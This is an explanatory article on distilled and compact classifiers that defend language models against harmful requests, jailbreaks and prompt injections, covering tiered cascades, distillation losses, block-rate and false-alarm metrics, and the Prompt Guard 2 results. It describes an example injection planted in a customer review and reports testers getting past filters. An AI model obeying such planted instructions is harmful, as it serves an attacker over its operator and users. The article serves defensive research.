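# Distilled classifiers as defences against prompt-based attacks: tiered designs and measured block rates

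## Prompt attacks, guard classifiers and how blocking is measured

A classifier used to defend a large language model is a separate program that scores how likely a text is to be an attack or a request for something forbidden. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts the answer off. Some of these classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy. Running a guard model on every message takes a lot of compute, so developers train much smaller classifiers to reproduce the labels or scores of a larger model. This process is called distillation, the smaller model is called a distilled classifier, and the larger one is its teacher. Developers usually arrange such classifiers in tiers, so that one that needs little compute screens all the traffic and passes doubtful cases to one that needs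 more.

### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections

Developers use classifiers to catch harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which people often confuse. Suppose a bookshop's website has an assistant built on a model whose developer trained it never to reveal the ending of a novel. A customer who asks who the murderer is has made a harmful request, at least by this model's rules, and the model will usually refuse. If the customer wraps the same question in a game and the model answers, the customer has written a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model give an answer it is trained to refuse. Now suppose the assistant also reads customers' reviews, and a rival has posted a review containing a line that tells the assistant to recommend the shop across the road. That line is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its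 operator or user. It is an indirect injection because it arrives in a web page. Indirect injections can also arrive in documents, e-mails and the results of software tools, and the customer may never see them.

Willison (2024) complained that people were using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish the two more precisely. A model's context contains the operator's system prompt, the user's message and data. The model should follow instructions in the first two and treat the data only as content. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to defeat the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, which is to override a trusted instruction. The two overlap, but an attack can be one without the other. Getting a translation tool to write code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the operator's rules.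 A trick question put to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no trusted instruction for it to override.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single attack strategies that work on most of the target questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions, so one lucky answer would not be enough.

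A detector for harmful requests, injections or jailbreaks may not detect the other two, because the evidence differs. A harmful request shows in its subject matter, but detecting an injection depends largely on where the text appears. Nothing in the rival's review is offensive, and the same line would be a legitimate instruction if the bookshop's owner had put it in the system prompt. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore treats injection as "instruction-boundary confusion" and not merely as harmful text. Classifiers for toxic language work well on overtly harmful prompts, but many jailbreaks contain nothing toxic and exploit the way a model follows instructions, as *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out.

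Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, ran several detectors on 3,918 prompts, about half of them injections. Llama Guard 3-1B, a general guard model from Meta, caught 42% of the injections. Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier that they also count as a general safety model, caught 37%. A classifier that the company ProtectAI had trained specifically on injections caught 86%. Each ran at its default threshold, so the choice of thresholds may account for part of the difference. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, distilled a classifier for seven categories of harmful content and left jailbreaks and injections to dedicated models.

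### Where a classifier can sit

The simplest place for a guard classifier is before the model, where it checks the prompt. It can block a request before the model does any computation, but it has to classify the request without seeing the model's answer.

Indirect injections call for a classifier on retrieved text and tool results, since the user's own prompt is innocent. The main difficulty is the volume of harmless material. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may read one tool result after another, nearly all of them clean, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) treats performance at a very low false-alarm rate as the figure that matters. The difficulty also depends on who runs the detector. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, distinguish an application developer, who screens only one application's queries, from a model provider, who screens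 everyone's. The provider's task is harder because its traffic includes a great deal of ordinary chat, in which users have no reason to attack themselves and any injection flag is probably a mistake.

A classifier can also check the output. Users expect answers to appear word by word, and a classifier that waited for the end would either delay the whole answer or act too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained theirs to estimate, at each token (a word or part of a word), whether the complete answer would be harmful. The system stops the stream once the score passes the threshold. The software has to stop the stream promptly. In their trials, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be an infrastructure fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

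An exchange classifier judges the output together with the prompt that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adopted this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after testers got past separate prompt and output filters, sometimes with answers that looked harmless without the question. Their exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of filters it replaced. An activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of the text, uses much less.

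### Why developers add a classifier, and why a small one

Training a model to refuse does not make it refuse reliably. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, reports a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic had included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% shows that the model's own training gave little protection against someone who had collected them. It does not estimate how often the model failed in ordinary use.

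A separate classifier is also easier to change than the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues generate their training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, so they can respond to a new threat by editing the list and retraining the classifier, without changing the model. An application developer who has no access to the model's training can still put a detector in front of it. The drawback, as Shire and Kim observe, is that a prompt wrongly blocked at the gateway never reaches the model, whereas a conversation can sometimes recover from an unnecessary refusal by the model itself.

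Developers turn to small classifiers because this extra program runs on everything, and nearly everything is harmless. The system of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the computation required. They say that any such safeguard must have reasonable running costs, no noticeable delay before the first word of an answer and few false alarms to be deployed. The pressure to use small classifiers is stronger on cheap hardware. According to da Cruz Filho and colleagues, open guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need seconds per request on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, while their small distilled text encoder needs about 24 milliseconds.

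### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and a classifier that stops 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests. The figures are invented, though Shire and Kim use the same ratio, 999 harmless requests to one attack, as their realistic case. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
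| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The block rate is the share of attack prompts that the defence stops, here 95 out of 100. Papers on machine learning call the same quantity recall, or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags, here 4,995 out of 99,900. Neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on it heavily. In the example it is 95 out of 5,090, or 1.9%, which means that the classifier turns away more than fifty harmless users for every attacker. If *p* is the share of attacks in the traffic, *b* the block rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

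precision = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, the share of flags that are right depends almost entirely on the ratio of *pb* to *f*. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly the share of attacks in the traffic, about 0.1% here.

Test sets with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts hide how often a detector's alerts are false when attacks are rare. Two detectors that Shire and Kim trained had F1 scores above 0.98 on such a set. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of attacks that are flagged, and precision, the share of flagged requests that are attacks. With nine harmless requests per attack, the detectors' precision was 89% and 81%, but with 999 it was 7.0% and 3.8%. AUROC, another popular measure, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case,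 so it doesn't reflect how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

The choice of harmless cases matters about as much. That same detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard. Shire and Kim found a wider spread in the false positive rate. Their best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts on security and related topics from public collections. Blocking a harmless prompt because it resembles an attack is known as over-defence. A test set made up only of attacks can't measure it, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues had to set aside 600 harmless prompts of their own because the public benchmarks they used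 for testing contained none.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result from the model and classifiers together. It can be much lower than the share of attacks that get past the classifier, because the model may still refuse. Anthropic's 4.4% uses this definition, but Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector lets it through, whatever the model does next.

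Developers cannot be certain which requests in live traffic were attacks, so they report the production refusal rate, the share of all real traffic that the classifiers refuse. In the worked example it would be 5.09%. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% for their final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes both justified and mistaken refusals, so the system mistakenly refused at most about 50 harmless requests per 100,000 requests. The rate does not measure how many attacks got through.

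### Moving the threshold

A developer who finds 4,995 false alarms intolerable can raise the threshold, so that the classifier flags only what it scores very high. The false positive rate falls, and the block rate falls with it. Jacob and colleagues published both rates at four settings for the best version of their injection detector, a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters. Applying those rates to the 100,000 requests of the example gives the following:

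| False positive rate | Block rate | Attacks stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 50 | 49% |

At the strictest setting, about half of the detector's flags are correct, and it misses about half of the attacks. Even these numbers slightly overstate its performance, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, which they advise others not to do. A developer has to set the threshold beforehand on other data. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

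Changing the threshold also cannot fix some errors. One of Shire and Kim's detectors gave a score of 0.9 or more to 32% of the harmless prompts chosen for their resemblance to attacks. A threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let through many real injections.

A larger classifier can stop more attacks at the same false positive rate. With the same training data and a false positive rate of 1%, Jacob and colleagues' smallest model, with 61 million parameters, stopped 8% of injections, while their largest stopped 95%. Performance did not rise steadily with size, since a model with 223 million parameters stopped 71% and one with 751 million stopped only 56%. But running an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 requests to find 100 attacks is a poor use of computation.

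A tiered design avoids this problem by sending flagged requests to a second classifier instead of refusing them. In the worked example, the 5,090 flags are too unreliable to justify refusals, but they make a good shortlist. One flagged request in 54 is an attack, compared with one in a thousand across all traffic, and the second classifier, which takes more compute to run, has to examine only a twentieth of the traffic. This arrangement is called a cascade, and the share of traffic that tier 1 passes to tier 2 is its escalation rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that because tier 1 no longer refuses requests, it can have a false positive rate that would be unacceptable in a classifier working alone. However, the five attacks that tier 1 missed never reach tier 2.

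## How a small classifier is distilled from a large one

To distil a classifier, a developer writes a policy, gathers prompts and has a larger model (the teacher) label them. The developer then corrects the teacher's known errors, trains a small classifier (the student) to reproduce the labels, sets its threshold, and tests it on prompts labelled by another source. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues published all of these steps for their harmful-content classifier, including those that turned out not to matter. Their method does not cover jailbreaks or prompt injections, so its block rates apply only to harmful requests.

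### The policy and the prompts

The policy lists what the classifier should flag. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues began with the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a public AI safety standard from MLCommons, and grouped them into seven categories: physical harm, hate and defamation, sexual content, self-harm, sensitive information, harmful advice and non-violent crime. They merged hazards when one had too little public data to train on alone, as with weapons, or when two were expressed in similar language. A prompt that fits none of the seven categories counts as safe.

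How the developer presents the policy to the teacher can change the labels substantially. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The model marked 30.2% as hostile when asked a single question. The share fell to 21.8% when the researchers split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Small classifiers trained on the two-question labels beat classifiers trained on human labels, but those trained on the single-question labels did not.

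The roughly 97,000 prompts for the harmful-content classifier came from 24 public datasets. Test prompts in the training data inflate the results, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared fingerprints of all the prompts and deleted any training prompt that also appeared in the test set. They also sorted the datasets by licence and trained the main version of each student only on the 75,000 or so prompts licensed for commercial use.

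Public datasets contain a limited range of harmful requests, so some developers generate more. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, used a language model to write 100,000 extra harmful prompts, which the teacher, Llama Guard 3, then labelled. The student was DeBERTa, a text encoder with 435 million parameters. The extra prompts raised its average AUPRC on four test sets from 0.796 to 0.836. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. F1, measured at one threshold, rose only from 0.727 to 0.736. Running the student took about a quarter of the compute needed to run the teacher.

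### The teacher and its errors

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose their teacher by testing candidate guard models on independently labelled prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 had the highest macro-F1, 0.517, and the fewest false alarms. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The 1-billion-parameter version was less suitable because it hardly ever assigned the labels for self-harm and sensitive information. The team does not know whether a larger teacher would have produced a better student, because their graphics card could not efficiently run models with more than 8 billion parameters.

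The teacher labelled each prompt as safe or listed the hazards it contained. At 3.4 prompts per second, it took about 7.9 hours to label the collection on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

Some of these verdicts were plainly wrong. The teacher often missed personal information, so the team added the sensitive-information label to all 1,711 prompts from a dataset of synthetic personal records. The teacher also labelled some prompts safe in two collections that contain only harmful requests. The team relabelled about 140 of these using the smaller Llama Guard, then 11 more using the category from the original dataset, and dropped the remaining 90. They kept the teacher's original labels on disk and applied the corrections only during training, which let them later measure the effect of the corrections.

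Developers also use a teacher to correct a dataset's labels. The teacher in *Protect* (2025) changed about 21% of the original labels, and most of the changes removed what the paper calls false positives. The 21% measures how often the teacher disagreed with the original labels. An independent check of the disputed items would be needed to measure how often the teacher was right.

### The distillation loss

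The teacher can give each training prompt a hard label, which is a yes-or-no verdict, or a soft label, which is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the teacher gives a prompt a 0.6 probability of being harmful. The hard label is "harmful", and training on it pushes the student's score towards 1. Training on the soft label pushes the score towards 0.6, so the student also learns that the prompt is a borderline case.

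The standard method of training on soft labels comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A neural classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let *vᵢ* be the teacher's logit for class *i* and *zᵢ* the student's. Their probabilities are

*pᵢ* = exp(*vᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*vⱼ*/*T*) for the teacher, and

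*qᵢ*(*T*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) for the student,

where the sums run over all the classes *j*. *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. If the teacher's logits are 4 for harmful and 0 for harmless, its probability of harm is 0.98 at *T* = 1 and 0.73 at *T* = 4. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, training minimises the loss

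*L* = −(1 − λ) *T*² Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*(*T*) − λ Σᵢ *yᵢ* log *qᵢ*(1),

where *yᵢ* is 1 for the class named by the hard label and 0 for the others. The first sum is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, and it is lowest when the two agree. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy with the hard labels. Setting λ = 1 removes the soft labels and leaves plain training on hard ones. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight on the hard labels.

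The factor *T*² keeps the two parts of the loss in proportion. How far training moves a logit depends on the gradient of the loss. Without its factors, the first sum has a gradient of (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)/*T* with respect to *zᵢ*. When the temperature is high and each model's logits average zero, this is approximately (*zᵢ* − *vᵢ*)/(*NT*²), where *N* is the number of classes. Raising the temperature would therefore shrink the influence of the soft labels without the factor *T*². The approximation also shows that at high temperatures the student in effect learns to match the teacher's logits.

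In their best-known test, Hinton and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft labels, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of soft labels, because the network that made 146 errors had no other protection against overfitting. In a second test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised all but 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, because the soft labels on other digits had taught it what a 3 looks like. Raising its score for that digit by a constant reduced the misses to 14, an accuracy of 98.6% on threes.

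### Hard labels against soft labels

The advantage of soft labels may be smaller in a safety classifier. In the digit experiment, much of the information lay in the probabilities the teacher gave to wrong answers. When the teacher gave a 2 a slight chance of being a 3 and almost none of being a 7, the student could learn which digits look alike. A classifier that decides only between harmful and harmless has just one wrong answer for each input, so its soft labels can show how confident the teacher is but not which classes resemble each other.

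The published results are mixed. Lee and colleagues tried several temperatures and got the best average AUPRC at zero, which turns the teacher's scores into hard labels, so they used hard labels throughout.

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, compressed a Meta guard model to 440 MB so that it could run on a phone. They cut it from 16 layers to 12, narrowed the remaining layers, stored the weights in 4 bits each, and reduced the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a verdict requires. Training the model on the logits of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard raised its F1 by 1.3 percentage points over standard fine-tuning. That experiment compares learning from a teacher with learning from the dataset's labels, so it does not isolate the effect of soft labels.

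Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared training an activation probe on soft labels from a large classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, with training it on hard labels from the pipeline that generated the synthetic training data. They report in a footnote that the two led to similar performance, but give no figures. A probe trained on the pipeline's labels has no teacher in the usual sense, so distillation was not necessary in this case, probably because the developers had generated the data from a written policy and already had labels for it. A developer with 97,000 unlabelled prompts from public datasets would still need a teacher to label them.

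Access to the teacher often determines the choice between hard and soft labels. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that the strongest models are often closed, so developers train students on the text these models produce. It also finds that mixing hard and soft labels works better than using either alone, but it studies students that generate text, not classifiers.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used hard labels. Their neural classifiers have seven outputs, each a score between 0 and 1 for one category, and the loss for category *k* is

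*Lₖ* = −*wₖyₖ* log *sₖ* − (1 − *yₖ*) log(1 − *sₖ*),

where *yₖ* is 1 if the corrected teacher label includes the category, *sₖ* is the student's score, and *wₖ* is a weight that makes up for rarity. The weight is the square root of the number of prompts outside the category divided by the number inside it, with a maximum of 12. Self-harm accounts for only about 1,300 of the 97,000 prompts, which gives a weight of about 8.6. A missed self-harm prompt then costs the student 8.6 times as much as an equally confident false alarm in that category. Without such a weight, a student can achieve a low loss by almost never predicting self-harm.

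### What the students blocked

The team set every threshold at 0.5. They had software to tune the thresholds, but their development data contained no harmless prompts, so tuning would have favoured lower thresholds without revealing the extra false alarms. They then tested the models on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, many of the latter chosen for their resemblance to harmful requests. In the table, a prompt counts as blocked if the model flagged it under any category.

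| Model | Harmful prompts blocked | Block rate | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 4,241 | 73.6% | 29 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 4,078 | 70.8% | 23 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 4,442 | 77.1% | 62 | 10.3% |

Qwen2.5-0.5B is a generative model that writes its verdict as text and is 16 times smaller than the teacher. DistilBERT is a text encoder with 66 million parameters, about 120 times smaller than the teacher. Both come close to the teacher's performance, but the table does not show that either is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model that blocks more also raises more false alarms, and changing the threshold of a single model produces the same pattern.

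The Qwen student raised six fewer false alarms than its teacher out of 600 prompts, a difference that Da Cruz Filho and colleagues emphasise. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the test prompts 1,000 times and recalculated each false-alarm rate. The resulting 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 2.3% to 5.3% for the student and 3.2% to 6.5% for the teacher. The student's advantage is clear only over the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the backup labeller, which flagged 11.5% of the harmless prompts.

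They also report that more than 98% of the prompts each of these models blocked were harmful. That figure is high largely because the test set had more than nine harmful prompts for every harmless one. If one request in a thousand were harmful, and the Qwen student blocked harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as in the test, about 1.8% of the requests it blocked would be harmful. The share would probably be higher if the harmless requests were ordinary ones.

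The next table gives macro-F1 on standard and adversarial harmful prompts, with confidence intervals in brackets, and the median time to classify one prompt on a six-core desktop processor. The standard prompts come from AILuminate, and the adversarial prompts come from a collection designed to test robustness to hostile phrasing.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard | Macro-F1, adversarial | False positive rate | Median time |
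|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% | not measured |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% | 24 ms |
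| MiniLM-L6 | 22 million | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% | 7.6 ms |
| Word and character counts | – | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% | 1.1 ms |
| BiLSTM | about 4 million | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% | 1.3 ms |
| TextCNN | about 4 million | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |

MiniLM-L6 is another text encoder, and BiLSTM and TextCNN are small neural networks that start with random representations of words instead of pre-trained ones.

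On adversarial prompts, DistilBERT and MiniLM match the teachers within the margin of error. The model that only counts words and character sequences scores highest of the students on standard prompts, but it flags a quarter of the harmless ones, presumably because a question about killing weeds uses many of the same words as a question about killing people. Macro-F1 stays near 0.5 even for the teacher because picking the right category out of seven is harder than detecting that a prompt is harmful.

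The 128-millisecond figure for Qwen is for a version compressed to 8 bits, which had a macro-F1 of 0.467 on standard prompts, down from 0.503. With only two processor cores, this version took 179 milliseconds and DistilBERT took 28. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues prefer DistilBERT for most purposes because it is about five times faster and scores higher on adversarial prompts, though using it to refuse requests outright would also block the harmless requests it wrongly flags.

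To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, they retrained TextCNN, the neural student that needs the least compute, leaving out or adding one thing at a time. Without the weights for rare categories, its block rate fell from 48.7% to 26.0% and its F1 on self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196. Its false positive rate also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, but only because it flagged fewer prompts overall. Leaving out the label corrections raised macro-F1 on standard prompts by 0.021, and adding the 22,000 prompts with non-commercial licences changed it by 0.005. Each variant was trained once, so differences of that size could be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger students, which might make better use of cleaner labels.

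### What a student inherits

A student learns the teacher's mistakes along with everything else. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, divide its expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(*P* ‖ *P*ₛ) + E[KL(*P*ₛ ‖ *P̂*)].

*P* is the true probability of each label given the text, *P*ₛ is the teacher's estimate of it, and *P̂* is the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and E is the average over possible training sets. More labels from the same teacher can shrink the second part by bringing the student closer to the teacher, but they cannot affect the first part, which is the distance between the teacher and the truth.

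Lu and Smith tested this with a small text encoder and two open models as annotators. On a collection of tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, the encoder reached 91.1% accuracy with human labels and 83.9% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter model. Macro-F1 fell much further, from 75.2% to 56.5%, because the annotator and the student both did badly on the rarer classes. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so this kind of error is especially harmful in a guard classifier. Having the annotator label each text several times and sending the inconsistent cases to people brought macro-F1 back to 74.1%, but repeated labelling uses up much of the saving.

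These annotators were small, and a stronger teacher can change the result. In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues found that encoders trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 outperformed encoders trained on 3,800 human labels when tested against human judgements. The machine labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human ones. Because the machine-trained encoders had more than six times as many examples, the result shows that the machine labels were better value for money, but not that each one was as good as a human label. The choice of teacher also affected the kind of error. With GPT-5.2, the balance of false positives and false negatives was similar to that with human labels, but other labelling set-ups led to too many flags on comments about border control and economic competition.

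The Qwen student trained by da Cruz Filho and colleagues inherited a labelling habit from its teacher. Llama Guard almost never assigned two categories to one prompt, and the student never did so on the entire test set. It is less clear whether the students also inherited their weakness on harmful advice. The teacher caught only about 14% of it on the full test set, and the students did no better. The researchers blame the category's definition, because models of such different sizes and designs all failed in the same way. They may be right, since the category overlaps with both ordinary advice and crime. However, all the students learned from the same teacher's labels, so they would probably have failed together even if the definition had been clear. Training students on independent labels for harmful advice would help to separate the two explanations.

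A student can, however, perform well without closely matching its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes fidelity (how well a student matches its teacher's predictions) from generalisation (how well it predicts the right answers on new data). In its experiments on image classifiers, students often differed considerably from their teachers even when they were large enough to match them. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between language model students' agreement with their teachers and their performance. The DeBERTa student of Lee and colleagues had a higher average AUPRC than its teacher, 0.836 against 0.772. Besides learning from the teacher, it had trained on a public dataset's own labels, and one of the four test sets came from that dataset.

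The test labels therefore have to come from a source other than the teacher. A student that copied Llama Guard perfectly would have a block rate of 100% on labels produced by Llama Guard, but 73.6% on the independent labels of da Cruz Filho and colleagues. A student that improved on the teacher would score worse than the copy on the teacher's labels. DistilBERT blocked 201 more harmful prompts than Llama Guard, so it must have caught at least 201 that Llama Guard had passed as safe. If Llama Guard had labelled the test set, each of those would have counted as a false alarm.

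Independent labels can also be wrong. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues produced theirs by mapping the categories of existing test collections onto their own seven, and they did not check the mapping against human judgement. An error in the mapping would affect the scores of both teacher and students, but it would matter less for the block-or-pass results, which depend only on whether a prompt is harmful at all.

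## Compact text classifiers for jailbreaks and prompt injection

A developer can also train a small classifier without a teacher, on prompts that already have labels. People who collect jailbreaks and injections usually know that these prompts are attacks, so they don't need a larger model to label them. PIGuard, PromptScreen and Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 appear to have been trained this way, so they are compact but not distilled in the strict sense.

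### From a prompt to a score

Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are encoders, language models that read a whole text at once and produce numbers instead of more words. The software splits the prompt into tokens, adds a marker token at the front, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates every token's numbers using those of the other tokens, an operation called attention. After the last layer, the marker's numbers carry information about the whole prompt, and a final step turns them into two logits, *z*₀ for harmless and *z*₁ for malicious. With two classes, the softmax gives a score of

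*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(*z*₀ − *z*₁)).

Equal logits give a score of 0.5, and a lead of 3 for "malicious" gives 0.95.

The classifier receives only the text, with no information about what the application is for or whether the line in the bookshop review came from the owner or a rival.

### Long documents

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, or somewhat less than 400 English words. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. A plain split can cut an instruction in half, so some developers use a sliding window, in which each segment starts before the previous one ends. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on scientific papers of about 10,000 tokens, cutting each paper into six parts and moving a 512-token window across each part in steps of 384 tokens. This gives 24 to 30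 windows per paper, and neighbouring windows within a part share 128 tokens.

The developer must then combine the window scores into one verdict. Xin and colleagues took the maximum, since a single malicious passage is enough to compromise a document. An average would hide that passage. If one window scores 1 and 26 others score 0, the average is 0.04.

The drawback of the maximum is that every window is another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless window with probability *f*, and errors in different windows are independent, it flags a harmless document of *n* windows with probability

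1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% per window and errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 24% of benign documents that are 27 windows long. Keeping the rate for whole documents at 1% would require a rate of about 0.04% per window. The true document rate is usually lower than this calculation gives, because windows overlap and share a subject, so their errors are correlated. Even so, a false positive rate measured on short prompts does not reliably predict performance on long documents.

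### Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa encoders. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, they flag a prompt only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, which Meta dropped as too broad to be useful. In *LlamaFirewall*, Meta's paper on the system that includes Prompt Guard 2, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain that the label caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for.

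The training data combine public collections of attacks and of harmless web text and prompts with synthetic attacks and attacks that testers had used on earlier versions. Because Meta names no teacher model, the classifier is counted here as compact rather than distilled, but this is an inference from the description.

Meta also changed the training objective. To the usual cross-entropy loss it added a penalty based on the energy of a prediction, a quantity that researchers use to recognise inputs unlike the training data. For two logits the standard definition is

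*E* = −log(exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁)),

which becomes strongly negative when either logit is large. The penalty applies when a harmless prompt produces a strongly negative energy. It discourages the classifier from becoming extremely confident about the harmless prompts in its training data, and Meta reports that this improves precision on unfamiliar text.

Meta tested the models on a private benchmark built from datasets that it had not used for training:

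| Model | AUROC, English | Block rate at 1% false positives, English | AUROC, multilingual | Time for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The first version had a high AUROC, but it scored a few harmless prompts so highly that a threshold set for 1% false positives missed nearly four in five attacks. Meta attributes the improvement to the new loss function, but it also enlarged the training data and narrowed the task, and it reports no experiment that separates the effects of the three changes.

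These times are for an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Scanning 27 windows one after another with the larger model would take about 2.5 seconds, so Meta's advice to scan in parallel matters for long documents. The smaller model is nearly five times faster but much weaker in languages other than English, probably because its base model had no multilingual pre-training.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections. They replayed recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the recording. Without a defence, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. The 86-million-parameter classifier reduced these figures to 7.5% and 47.0%. The model card reports a larger effect,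 with 81.2% of attacks prevented at a threshold that reduces the agents' usefulness by 3%. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that the benchmark covers a narrow class of injections and that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

### Trigger words and over-defence

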